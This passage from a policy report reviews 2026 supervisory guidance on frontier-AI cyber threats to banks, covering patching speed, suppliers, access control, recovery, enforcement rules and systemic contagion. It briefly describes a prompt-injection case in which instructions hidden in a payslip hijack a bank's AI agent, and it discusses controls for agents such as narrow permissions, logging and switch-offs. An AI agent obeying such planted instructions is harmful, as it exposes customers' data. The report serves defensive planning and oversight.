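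Buch also suggests that banks repair equipment at the edge of the network first, then cloud systems and their own data centres, with special attention to critical internal systems and security tools. She adds that a threat may also start inside the network, so banks can't put off fixing internal flaws indefinitely. New York asks firms to speed up repairs of flaws that attackers are known to use, especially on internet-facing systems, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks*.

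No British, Canadian, Australian, Hong Kong or ECB text sets a maximum number of days for fixing a flaw. In Britain, the FCA and its co-signatories want firms to fix flaws "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale". ASIC mentions daily patching, but only to say that firms should consider its difficulties when they review how they identify, test and approve patches.

Britain's Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG) comes closest to giving a figure for repair times. It brings together banks, insurers and market infrastructures with the Bank of England, the FCA, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre. A Bank of England director and an executive of the trade association UK Finance co-chair it. A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) reports that CMORG's voluntary guidance of June 2026 expects repair times to fall from weeks to days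 and sometimes hours. CMORG also expects firms to weigh this speed against the effect on services.

Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026) lists what CMORG thinks firms need to move this fast. They should agree emergency repair routes in advance, set targets that depend on the risk, and use other protection where they can't patch immediately. They should also record in their risk appetite that they support rapid repairs, including the trade-off with keeping services available. This would help engineers who have to choose between leaving a flaw open and disrupting services.

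CMORG's influence extends beyond its members. The British authorities direct firms to its publications, and Buch lists the June guidance among her references, so a eurozone bank writing its action plan may well borrow from it. CMORG's timescale is the most demanding, which is unusual for an industry group. This may be partly because a voluntary group can set an ambitious goal without having to decide what happens to a firm that misses it.

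Supervisors acknowledge that faster patching creates risks and takes staff time. OSFI warns that frequent updates can cause outages and wants firms to streamline testing so that they can handle more updates. Buch is giving banks more time by moving the deadline for an annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027. She may also adjust inspections and follow-up work that would occupy the same staff. The later deadline is sensible because the people who fill in the questionnaire often know which systems need repair.

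New York also wants people to test and review AI-generated code before it goes into use, and APRA asks for robust security testing of such code. Buch wants banks to replace or update outdated systems, or to add extra protection where replacement isn't feasible. This could be among the most expensive requests in the guidance, because many banks run core systems that are decades old.

### Suppliers and open-source software

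The British statement is the clearest on open-source software. The FCA and its co-signatories want firms to be able to identify, monitor and manage the outside applications, libraries and services built into their networks. They also want firms to be ready to fix large numbers of flaws found by third parties.

A bank can use its contracts with paid suppliers to require fast repairs. Buch wants arrangements for rapid repairs in contractual terms and service level agreements, which set out how well and how quickly a supplier must perform. The mortgage bank might require the maker of its application site to report a serious flaw within a day, offer a temporary workaround and have staff available at weekends. New York likewise advises firms to tell their suppliers exactly what repairs they expect. A mid-sized bank may get such terms from a small software company, but it has little chance of getting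 them from a giant cloud provider that offers every customer the same contract.

The bank has no contract with the two volunteers who maintain the payslip library, so it can't demand a faster patch. It can help write one, pay for maintenance, switch to another library or isolate the part of its system that uses this one. Little of the guidance covers helping maintainers, although this would often be the cheapest way to shorten the wait for a patch.

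APRA concentrates on AI suppliers. It found that some firms depended on one provider for many uses, and few had a tested plan for replacing a critical provider. Contracts often lacked specific terms on audits, model changes or incident notification. APRA expects firms to map their AI supply chains, including their suppliers' own suppliers, and to work out whether they could switch in practice. The June export order, which cut off two of Anthropic's models within hours, shows why an exit plan is worth testing even when the supplier is secure.

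HKMA also wants banks to make sure that any outside company they need for recovery after a break-in has enough resources "to step up in times of need". But if many banks use the same security firm and an attack hits them all on one day, the firm may not be able to help them all as planned, even if each bank tested its contract separately.

### Access control and network separation

When no patch exists, a bank can still limit how far an intruder gets. Buch tells banks to assume that attackers will get past the outer defences and to divide their networks into segments with barriers between them. At the mortgage bank, the server that opens payslips should be able to pass on one applicant's file but have no route to the archive of other applicants' files.

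Several supervisors recommend a "zero trust" approach, in which a system checks every access request, even those from inside the network. Buch applies this to people, devices, programs and the accounts that programs use to communicate with each other. Many older banking systems accept requests from the internal network without checking them, so zero trust would require changing the systems themselves as well as the barriers between them.

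The New York letters contain the most concrete advice on logins. According to Greenberg Traurig, they recommend phishing-resistant methods such as hardware tokens and authenticator apps with number matching. With number matching, the user types a number from the login screen into a phone app. This stops people from approving a request by reflex, but a fake website can still show the victim the right number. A physical security key that checks the site's address is therefore safer.

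New York also asks for strict identity checks before anyone changes the device tied to an account. Without them, a criminal can get past even a strong login method by calling the help desk, claiming to be an employee who has lost a phone and having a new one registered. OSFI also asks for cryptographic checks on internal communications, which could let a treasurer confirm that an urgent payment instruction came from the finance director and not from someone using AI to imitate the director's voice.

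Employees and programs with more access than they need also put firms at risk. ASIC asks firms to review users' privileges regularly and to watch for insiders who might misuse them. APRA found that firms' systems for managing access had not adapted to AI agents, which can hold accounts and act on their own. CMORG recommends governing AI as if it always had privileged access, according to Financial Institutions News. In practice, a bank would give each agent its own account with narrow rights, log what it does and be able to switch it off.

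### AI-assisted defence

Supervisors disagree most about how strongly to recommend AI tools for defence. OSFI recommends them most strongly, warning that institutions without them could face "a widening capability gap". The FCA and its co-signatories say that firms "should consider" automated and AI-enabled defences. Buch accepts AI-based scanning where appropriate, but only after a thorough assessment of benefits and risks, and under human oversight. APRA and ASIC report that tools which firms can govern, measure and use at scale remain limited, and insist that such tools do not replace basic security.

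A firm that decides against such tools should be able to explain why. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) advises British firms to record their reasons either way. This is a law firm's reading, not the regulator's rule, but it is an easy precaution. A firm told that it "should consider" these tools will find it hard to prove a year later that it did, unless it made a note at the time.

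Smaller firms may not be able to use the most capable models, because developers restrict access to them. In June APRA asked large lenders to share tools and insights with smaller rivals, according to Cyber Daily's *APRA instructs major lenders to share cyber insights* (2026). Crisanto and colleagues report that the request was aimed particularly at firms with early access to frontier models. A bank can share a list of flaws more easily than the model that found them, because developers forbid customers from passing on access.

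The FCA's *Frontier AI cyber resilience*, published on 2 September, is the best public account of firms' experience with these tools. The regulator asked firms how they were using and testing frontier models and preparing for attacks, then summarised their answers, mainly for small and medium-sized firms. It did not say how many firms responded, measure their results or test their claims. The review is therefore a useful description of common problems, but it can't show how common they are or how much the tools improve security.

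Firms told the FCA that models find flaws faster than people can deal with them. Many findings are technically possible but irrelevant, and specialists have to sort them. Even after they discard a large share, the genuine flaws put heavy pressure on engineers and on the teams that test and approve changes. Some firms therefore start with a small trial to see where findings pile up before they produce more.

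Firms also reported that their results depended less on which model they used than on its "harness", meaning the tools, data, permissions and human checks around it. A model given data on which server handles mortgage payments can rank a flaw there above the same flaw on a machine that prints visitor badges. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026), an article published the same day, draws a similar lesson from a forum where firms exchange experience. Neither text sets new expectations. The finding about harnesses is encouraging for a bank without access to a restricted model, because it can prepare the inventory and the approval process with the models it already has.

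Several firms told the FCA that models can combine flaws with low severity ratings into a serious attack. A bank that fixes everything rated "critical" and leaves the rest for the quarterly update may therefore leave a complete attack route open. When deciding what to fix first, these firms now pay more attention to what an attacker could reach by a given route, and which services would stop, than to the rating of each flaw. This requires far more knowledge of the bank's own systems than sorting flaws by severity.

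### Response and recovery

The HKMA expects break-ins to become more likely and asks banks to review their playbooks, the written instructions for particular kinds of attack. Buch suggests rehearsing for large numbers of very fast attacks, a zero-day that exposes many systems at once, ransomware or the deliberate destruction of data, and the failure of a cloud service or other supplier. A bank that only practises for one infected laptop would have to write new exercises, and some of these should assume that its usual security company is busy elsewhere.

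The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) gives unusually specific advice on backups. It had already recommended a secure tertiary data backup, a third copy of essential data kept apart from a bank's main systems and ordinary backup. It now asks banks that have one to look for improvements, and banks that decided against one to reconsider. The third copy matters because an intruder with administrator rights can delete the ordinary backup before attacking the originals.

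A backup is useful only if the bank can restore it in time. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, New York advises firms to test their backups and whether they can recover within their target time, and to prepare to tell customers about a long interruption. OSFI also wants firms to test under realistic conditions. For the mortgage bank, a realistic test would mean rebuilding a whole service, not just one folder, on clean machines and without the normal login system, which an attacker may also have compromised.

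APRA and ASIC also ask firms about reconnecting to other institutions after a break-in. Other banks and payment system operators may refuse to exchange data with the affected bank until they are sure the intruder has gone. The bank should agree with them beforehand on what proof they will want. Otherwise, it could restore every system and still be unable to send a payment.

CMORG suggests firms explore automating the first steps of containment, such as disconnecting a machine that behaves strangely. Automation can react in seconds but may disconnect the wrong machine. Financial Institutions News reports that CMORG wants AI agents to "fail safely". A bank might therefore let an agent isolate an employee's laptop on its own but require a person's approval before it acts on the payment system.

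### A flaw on a Friday afternoon

Suppose the mortgage bank buys the software for its online application site from a supplier. At 3 pm on a Friday, the supplier warns customers that a flaw lets outsiders run commands on the site's servers. It hopes to send a patch by noon on Saturday. The main steps the bank takes next follow from the guidance, though no single supervisor asks for everything it does.

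By 3.30 the duty security manager has found the product in the inventory. It runs on two public servers and a test machine that nobody has used since the spring. Without the inventory, staff would spend the evening searching and might miss the test machine.

There is no patch yet, so the bank has to leave the site open or close it. APRA and ASIC advise deciding this in advance, and months ago the board authorised the head of technology to close any service except payments for up to 48 hours. She takes the site offline at 4.30, an hour and a half after the warning. Staff cut the servers' connection to the customer database and switch off the test machine. Branches and the telephone line take urgent applications, and the bank puts up a notice it had already written for such a closure.

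Closing the site doesn't remove an intruder who broke in last week. From 5 pm, two analysts search a month of login and network records for commands that the servers should never have run. An AI tool sorts the records and marks 40 entries as suspicious. By 9 pm, the analysts have checked them all and found a harmless explanation for each. If they had found an intruder, they would have had to replace passwords, look for the intruder elsewhere in the network and rebuild the servers from a backup made before the break-in, which might have kept the site closed for days.

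The patch arrives at noon on Saturday. The bank has already agreed an emergency route for repairs, as CMORG advises, so nobody has to wait for the next change committee or the usual Sunday-night maintenance. Staff test the patch on a copy of the site for three hours. At 3 pm they install it on one server. When nothing has gone wrong after an hour, they install it on the other. They reconnect the database, run a few trial applications and reopen the site at 6 pm.

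Customers have been without the site for 25 and a half hours. If the bank had kept the site open and followed its usual eleven-day routine, attackers could have used the flaw until the Wednesday of the week after next. On Monday the security manager tells the risk committee how long the flaw was exposed, how long the service was down and why the old test machine was still connected. The bank also asks the supplier how long it had known about the flaw.

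The plan depends on people being at work on a Friday night. Staffing one post around the clock takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks, before accounting for holidays or sickness. A mid-sized bank would probably pay an outside firm to watch its systems and keep its own engineers on call. Even this may be a serious expense for a small credit union, and ASIC accepts that measures should be proportionate to a firm's size, nature and complexity.

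The decision would be much harder if the flaw were in the payment system. Shutting it down for a day could leave customers unable to buy food or pay wages. If the bank had no backup system, it might reasonably keep the service running under close watch until the patch arrived. Japan's authorities ask managers to consider a shutdown but set no threshold, so managers have to decide how much danger justifies closing a service.

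### Is this only ordinary security advice?

Almost everything the mortgage bank did that weekend would have been good practice ten years ago. Security professionals call such routines cyber hygiene, and one could fairly object that supervisors are repeating old advice and adding a reference to frontier AI. The supervisors partly agree. The FCA and its co-signatories state in a footnote that they do not intend to introduce new expectations, and Greenberg Traurig notes that New York's letters create no new legal requirements.

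ASIC takes the usual position that the expectations are old "but the environment in which they must operate has changed". Buch sees no entirely new risks but expects the familiar ones to materialise much faster and on a larger scale. Crisanto and colleagues conclude the same from their survey of authorities, describing the change as one of speed and intensity.

This reply is convincing where speed decides the outcome. A bank that patches monthly and has a risk committee that meets every two weeks may have good hygiene by the old standard, but it would have failed on that Friday. The Mexican breach also supports the emphasis on basics, because the defences there were weak. Some of the advice has changed in substance too. Few banks had to manage AI agents as users five years ago, and ranking flaws one at a time made more sense when attackers needed weeks to combine them.

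The reply is a weaker defence of how few numbers the guidance contains. If speed is what has changed, firms need to know how fast they must patch. Under guidance to patch "more quickly", a bank could go from 60 days to 50 and report progress. A single deadline would be wrong for many patches, but supervisors could require each firm to set its own limits for different kinds of system and report how often it misses them. If a bank's action plan set a limit of 48 hours for internet-facing systems, for example, its supervisor could check whether the bank met it. CMORG already recommends targets and reports of this kind, and Buch asks banks to include patching in the measures and tolerance thresholds of their risk appetite.

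## How the guidance is enforced and tested

A supervisor can't fine a bank just for ignoring a letter that creates no new duty, but it can act if the weakness described in the letter also breaks an older, binding rule. British rules limit how long a service may be down, while EU and New York rules also cover how firms find and fix flaws. American federal examiners have broad powers over unsafe banks, but since November 2026 most of them can formally criticise a weakness only if it threatens the bank's finances or breaks the law.

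### Britain's limits on disruption

Britain's operational resilience rules took effect in March 2022. A bank must list its important business services, those whose disruption could seriously harm customers, the bank or the financial system. For each one it sets an impact tolerance, the most disruption it could allow before the harm became intolerable, usually expressed in hours or days. It then works out which people, systems and suppliers the service needs, and tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. Since 31 March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in such scenarios.

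The mortgage bank might set a tolerance of 48 hours for online applications and 12 hours for card payments. When it closed its application site because of the flaw announced on a Friday, customers could not use the site for 25.5 hours. That was well within the tolerance for applications, but would have been more than double the tolerance for card payments. A tolerance therefore gives engineers some idea of how long they can interrupt a service to repair it.

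Impact tolerances are less useful against theft. An intruder who copied every applicant's payslip without stopping the site might not push the bank over any limit measured in hours. For such a theft, regulators would rely on general rules about systems and controls, and on data protection law. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority used such general rules in December 2022 to fine the bank TSB £48.65 million over a failed computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts in 2018, before the resilience rules existed.

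### Rules on fixing flaws in the EU and New York

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied directly to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Its detailed standards cover patching in more detail than any of the 2026 letters. A firm must scan the systems behind its critical functions for vulnerabilities at least once a week and track the open-source libraries those systems use. It must also set its own deadlines for installing patches and have a procedure for escalating cases where it can't meet them.

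DORA also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of that notice. In 2023, the European Central Bank fined the Spanish bank Abanca about €3.1 million under an earlier reporting rule of its own, for knowingly reporting a cyber attack late.

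New York's cybersecurity regulation requires licensed firms to fix vulnerabilities promptly, starting with the riskiest. Firms must also have staff or outsiders conduct a penetration test every year, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Each April, the chief executive and the head of information security must sign a statement that the firm complied in all material respects, or acknowledge where it did not. This signed statement may carry more weight with directors who find supervisory letters vague.

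Many of these rules draw on international standards, which bind firms only once a national authority adopts them. Crisanto and colleagues list the main ones. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, expects them to map what their critical operations depend on and have a documented policy on patching. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors wants insurers to set impact tolerances and keep an up-to-date inventory of critical services. Payment and settlement systems have the strictest target, as they are expected to plan to resume critical operations within two hours. Guidance from 2016 adds that they should not restart in a way that spreads the damage, which could easily happen if an intruder were still inside.

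### How a slow patch becomes a finding

Suppose the mortgage bank's policy gives staff seven days to install patches for serious flaws on systems that outsiders can reach. The two volunteers publish their patch for the payslip library on 1 March, and the bank installs it on 10 April, 40 days later. Nobody exploits the flaw in the meantime.

In June, an examiner asks for the records of 50 serious patches. The bank installed 20 of them late, and for 12 of those nobody recorded a reason or approved an extension. The examiner then asks whether the bank protected itself in another way. If it had switched off payslip uploads on 2 March, the delay would matter much less. If it hadn't, and the risk committee had seen only the number of patches installed, the finding might cover the board's oversight as well as the engineers' work. Since the patch is already installed, the bank would have to fix its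 process by an agreed date.

| Supervisor | Rule the bank may have broken | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| UK: FCA, Prudential Regulation Authority | General rules on systems and controls; impact tolerances, if an attack could have stopped an important service for too long | Independent review at the bank's expense, restrictions, fine |
| Eurozone: ECB | DORA's duty to set patch deadlines and escalate missed ones | Binding order to improve, higher capital requirement, penalty |
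| New York: Department of Financial Services | Duty to fix vulnerabilities promptly according to risk | Settlement with a fine and required repairs |
| US: Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | Information security standards for banks | Informal suggestion, demand for a written plan, or formal criticism if the case meets the new test |

The letters about frontier AI matter for enforcement because the binding rules use words such as "timely" and "appropriate". Buch's July 2026 letter to chief executives of eurozone banks creates no new duty, but it changes what counts as meeting the existing one. It warned that familiar risks would materialise much faster, so a bank that might have argued in 2020 that 40 days was normal for the industry would now find that argument harder to make.

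New York has already punished a company for being slow to fix a flaw. In December 2018, a tester working for First American, a large title insurer, found that outsiders could open documents containing customers' personal data by changing a web address. The company rated the problem as low risk and left it open until a journalist reported it in May 2019. New York brought its first charges under its cybersecurity regulation against the company in 2020 and settled for $1 million in November 2023. The case is a weak deterrent because it took more than three years and ended with a fine that a large insurer could easily afford.

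### Tests that imitate attackers

Threat-led penetration tests check whether an attacker could get into a bank's systems, which examiners cannot tell from patch records alone. Under DORA, authorities select important firms for such a test at least once every three years. Specialists first study who would attack the firm and how. A hired "red team" then uses those methods against the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks, while only a few employees know about the test. Afterwards, the red team and the firm's defenders review the attack together, and the firm writes a repair plan. The Bank of England has run a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014.

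Unlike the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, these tests include real defenders who may notice and respond. If the red team used a frontier model, the tests would be the best available evidence of whether such a model can break into a well-run bank. But they are slow and expensive, and a pass in early 2025 doesn't show whether a bank could withstand attackers with Mythos-class models.

A cyber stress test starts after the defences have failed. In 2024 the ECB asked 109 banks how they would respond if an attack had corrupted the databases of their core systems. It made 28 of them carry out an actual recovery test and visited them to check the results. The ECB concluded that the banks had response plans but still needed to improve. It used the results in its yearly assessment of each bank, but they did not directly add to capital requirements. This kind of test suits frontier AI well,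 because a bank has to restore its data whether a person or an AI model corrupted it.

Crisanto and colleagues report that BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, has created a division for "IT spotlight" inspections, which are targeted and take far less time than a full review. BaFin could use one to examine only emergency patching at several banks in the weeks after a new model appears. These inspections can't replace full reviews, because they may miss weaknesses that become visible only when examiners follow a service through all its systems.

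The Hong Kong Monetary Authority is working with banks on a new testing framework for response and recovery. The authority already has a scheme for simulated attacks, and the new framework is meant to strengthen what banks do after a break-in.

### Closer questioning in October

By the autumn, supervisors were asking banks about much more than patches. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026), published by Reuters on 13 October, reported that three leading American regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks whether they used Chinese models, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

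According to unnamed sources, the Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks for better recovery plans because they feared serious disruption to financial markets sooner than they had expected. An unnamed executive at a large European bank worried about major damage within six months. These were concerns rather than forecasts, but there had been a recent attack. CrowdStrike said that month that somebody in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Claude Code to hack South Korean banks.

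The American questions built on earlier ones. In July, *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) described examiners asking in routine examinations how banks govern AI, manage its suppliers and switch it off in an emergency. Most of these questions concern AI that banks have chosen to use, and good answers to all of them would not show that a bank can install patches quickly.

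### How American examiners work

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises 961 national banks and savings associations and 49 branches and agencies of foreign banks. Its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026) sets out the requirements it can enforce. Standards issued under federal banking law require a bank to have an information security programme that protects customer data against anticipated threats. Another rule requires a bank to notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that a sufficiently serious computer incident has occurred.

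The OCC fully examines each bank, including its technology, every 12 to 18 months. It can examine banks more often and monitors them between examinations. According to the report, published in June, examiners had found problems with patch management and with systems their makers no longer support. When examiners want a bank's board to correct a problem, they usually issue a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a formal but confidential criticism that the agency follows up. Serious cases can lead to public orders and fines.

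Two changes in September 2026 did little to adapt this system to faster attacks. The OCC reorganised the work programme its examiners use for cybersecurity but did not add or change any procedures, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Updates Cybersecurity Supervision Work Program Structure, Keeps Procedures Unchanged* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026) reports that the federal agencies also let more community banks go 18 months between examinations. The AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of hacking task leading models can manage doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about fourteenfold between examinations 18 months apart.

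### Tailoring oversight to size

Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve wants boards and managers to take the lead in preventing cyber incidents. She also argues that oversight should depend on a bank's size and complexity, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman* on 29 September. In June, she told Congress that frontier models had dramatically sped up the discovery of vulnerabilities, including in banking.

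There are good practical reasons to tailor guidance to a bank's size. Of the OCC's 961 banks, 695 have less than $1 billion in assets, and few of those could staff a security team around the clock. A rule written for JPMorgan Chase would either overwhelm them or be too general to be useful to JPMorgan. But an automated attack takes little effort to repeat, so attackers no longer need to ignore small banks, many of which run the same software. It makes more sense to tailor how a bank shows that it is secure than whether it has to fix an exposed flaw. Crisanto and colleagues similarly support proportionate rules above a sound baseline for every institution.

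The OCC is also considering lighter requirements for some very large banks. In December 2025, it proposed that its stricter risk governance standards generally apply from $700 billion in assets, up from $50 billion.

### A higher bar for formal criticism

On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state banks, finalised a rule on when they can act against a bank. It took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Under the rule, a practice is "unsafe or unsound" only if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and either has materially harmed the bank's financial condition or is likely to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

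The test for an MRA is similar, but examiners may also issue one for a violation of banking law or regulation (Morgan Lewis, 2026). In Consumer Finance Monitor's view, the most important change may be that examiners must connect a finding to objective facts and a material financial risk, and can't simply point to a gap in a bank's procedures. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

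This makes the slow patch much harder to criticise. Suppose the mortgage bank has $500 million in capital, and the examiner puts the chance that late patching leads to a $20 million break-in at 10% a year. The break-in would cost 4% of the bank's capital and probably wouldn't happen this year, so the examiner would struggle to call material harm likely. The case for criticism would be stronger if the flaw could stop all payments for a week and frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, because the rule counts damage to liquidity as financial harm.

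Under the rule, the examiner could still make informal observations about weak procedures, though the agencies have said they won't treat these like MRAs. The information security standards also remain in force, and the OCC can demand a written plan from a bank that doesn't meet them. It is unclear how often the OCC will do this for slow patching.

In *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the OCC and the FDIC argue that examiners should spend their limited time on the risks most likely to make banks fail. They cite Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023 because of weak finances. Supporters of the rule complained that many findings concerned non-financial risks and took up a growing share of bank employees' time. Opponents replied that poor procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble, and that supervisors who wait until harm is likely will often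 act too late. They also warned that requiring harm to be likely could stop examiners from addressing improbable but very damaging events. The agencies kept the word "likely" and declined to define it with a percentage or a time period.

The opponents have the better argument on cyber risk. Losses on bad loans often build up over months in figures that an examiner can read, whereas a security weakness may cause no loss until the day of a break-in. The test is also harder to apply to large banks, because they can absorb bigger losses. The agencies exempted cases against individuals from the new definition because one person's misconduct would rarely do material harm to a large institution. A single unpatched system raises much the same problem. The agencies say they expect more prudence from a riskier bank, but an examiner would still have to show the financial harm.

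Sanneh (2026), in American Banker's *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, says the result shifts responsibility from supervisors to banks. Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has asked regulators to scrap the new limits because they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

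### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

Two days after the rule took effect, the OCC gave its examiners *Super Intelligence* (2026), a guide to banks' use of AI. The title comes from Executive Order 14434, which replaced "artificial intelligence" with Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", so the guide covers ordinary AI systems. The OCC prepared the guide with AI's help, and a person reviewed and approved it.

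The framework covers everyday business such as lending decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. Its main principle is that controls should depend more on what could go wrong and how much freedom a system has than on how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

The suggested controls for agents begin with a written record of each agent's purpose, who may use it, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person must step in. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes two kinds of human control. A person "in the loop" approves an action before the agent takes it, while a person "on the loop" watches and can intervene. Approving every action may be impractical for a system that makes thousands of decisions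 an hour, but a person who is only watching may notice a mistake too late. Banks may also test whether they can suspend an agent that goes wrong and carry on without it.

The cybersecurity part covers access rights, the integrity of data and models, secure development, monitoring and recovery. Its most useful suggestion is to treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of the attack surface, meaning all the places where an attacker could try to get in. Suppose a criminal hides instructions in a payslip that the mortgage bank's agent reads. That one document could expose every customer's data if the agent can search the whole customer archive, but the criminal gains little if the agent can open only that applicant's file.

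The framework covers AI that attackers use against banks in much less detail. It would help an examiner ask about the payslip agent, but not about the payslip library, which contains no AI. It mentions defence against cyber threats as a benefit of AI, and it briefly covers outside agents that deal with a bank through its normal channels. It sets no deadlines for patching and doesn't address how a bank would survive an attack by a Mythos-class model.

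The OCC's framework isn't binding. The OCC wrote it for examiners, and banks don't have to assess themselves against it or treat AI as a separate category of risk. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reported that examiners should adapt their work to a community bank's size and complexity. Banks will probably still read the framework closely, since it shows what an examiner may ask.

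### Whether the existing rules are enough

Most authorities think they can manage with the rules they have. Crisanto and colleagues, who work or worked at the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, found them reinforcing existing frameworks instead of creating special regimes for AI. In a paper that gives their own views and not the institution's, the three support this approach and argue that existing standards already cover much of what a firm needs to do before, during and after an attack.

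The finding is good evidence of what authorities believe, but weaker evidence that they are right, because many of them helped write the rules. Crisanto and colleagues also see gaps and want additions for autonomous AI, including activity logs, human approval for high-impact actions and a reliable way to stop an agent. They also call for more investment in supervisors' expertise.

In January 2026, before Mythos, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for a "wait and see" approach to AI and called for AI-specific stress tests. Some people who spoke to Anand and colleagues expected more formal guidance in certain jurisdictions. Warren, by contrast, mainly wants examiners to regain the freedom they had before the recent changes.

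DORA requires firms to set their own patching deadlines and escalate the ones they can't meet. This is a better model than a fixed deadline, such as 48 hours for any flaw that attackers already use. A fixed deadline would be easy to check and would stop a bank from claiming that 40 days is prompt, but it would be wrong for many patches. A minimum standard could also bar firms from leaving the deadline blank or setting it at six months for a system on the public internet.

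Supervisors in the EU and New York could do most of this under existing rules. British supervisors could come close by asking firms for patching limits alongside their impact tolerances. The case for legal change is strongest in the United States, where federal examiners can identify slow patching but may no longer be able to require a bank to fix it.

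## Shared dependencies and international coordination

A bank that installs every patch within hours can still be unable to pay its customers if a supplier it shares with other banks fails. Examiners mostly look at one firm at a time, and most of the 2026 guidance is addressed to individual firms. In an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue that AI threatens financial stability more through the scale of attacks than through new kinds of attack. Banks use the same cloud services, operating systems and payment networks, so AI could let attackers find and exploit a flaw in any of these at many firms at once.

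### How one flaw could spread

Suppose the flawed payslip library is part of a document-reading service that the mortgage bank and eleven other banks buy from the same company. An attacker who learns of the flaw then has twelve possible targets. Such overlaps are common. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) watches for dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) describes the technology at different banks as often the same or substantially similar. In 2023, long before Mythos, a criminal group used a single zero-day in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations.

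The attacker next has to adapt the exploit to each bank's network. Doing this by hand for twelve banks might take a team several weeks, long enough for the first victims to warn the rest. AI agents working in parallel might reach all twelve in one night. This claim is mostly inferred from laboratory tests in which nobody was defending the network. No known attack has used AI to disable several well-defended banks at the same time.

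Services then stop at the banks where the attacker succeeds and at some of the others, which switch off their systems because they can't tell whether they are affected, and the supplier can't help twelve customers at once. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) includes such precautionary shutdowns among the ways trouble could spread from a shared supplier. CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 is good evidence for this step, although no attacker was involved. The ESRB cites estimates that the update cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion.

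Banks that don't use the document service can now run short of cash. In a hypothetical example, a healthy bank starts the day with £200 million in its account at the central bank, expects to receive £900 million from other banks, and has to pay out £1 billion. Three of the affected banks can't send their combined £400 million share of the £900 million, so the healthy bank has only £700 million to cover £1 billion of payments.

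A bank that is £300 million short can borrow the money from the central bank if it has enough good collateral. It can also delay some payments, but that leaves the banks due to receive them short. If £350 million of its payments were going to the stricken banks, it could hold those back and make all the others, but the stricken banks' customers would have to wait for their money.

No cyber attack has yet caused several large banks to fail to pay on the same day, but smaller disruptions have occurred. In November 2023, ransomware disabled the American brokerage arm of the Chinese bank ICBC. According to press reports, the firm could not settle trades in US government bonds normally, so it temporarily owed BNY Mellon $9 billion and its parent had to put in money. Adrian and colleagues point to two technical failures: a February 2025 outage of TARGET, the eurozone's settlement system, and a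 2023 fault in the Bank of England's payment system. Both disrupted core markets, but neither caused a financial crisis.

The final step, a loss of confidence, has the weakest evidence. Customers of the affected banks can't access their money, and customers of healthy banks may move their savings in case their own bank is next. The ESRB warns that people might transfer money to other countries. An April 2024 IMF study found only modest withdrawals from smaller American banks after cyber attacks, and no significant run. Corrupted records would probably frighten people more than an outage, because a bank might not know how much money each customer had.

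### How likely the worst case is

The Bank of England describes three possible futures but gives no probabilities for them. In the mildest, defenders fix flaws faster than attackers can use them, and firms' main problems are constant patching and reliance on a few AI companies. In the middle case, large banks cope, but a failure at a small shared supplier, or in energy or telecoms, stops several firms at once. In the worst, unfixed flaws pile up across the industry because attackers get better models quickly and firms adapt slowly.

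Events since July have made the mildest scenario less likely. It depended on models not gaining much more hacking ability and on that ability not spreading quickly to attackers. GPT-6 Astra has since solved the Zero Energy range, and anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is roughly equal to Mythos 5. The third condition, that defenders adapt fast enough, is hard to judge from published figures.

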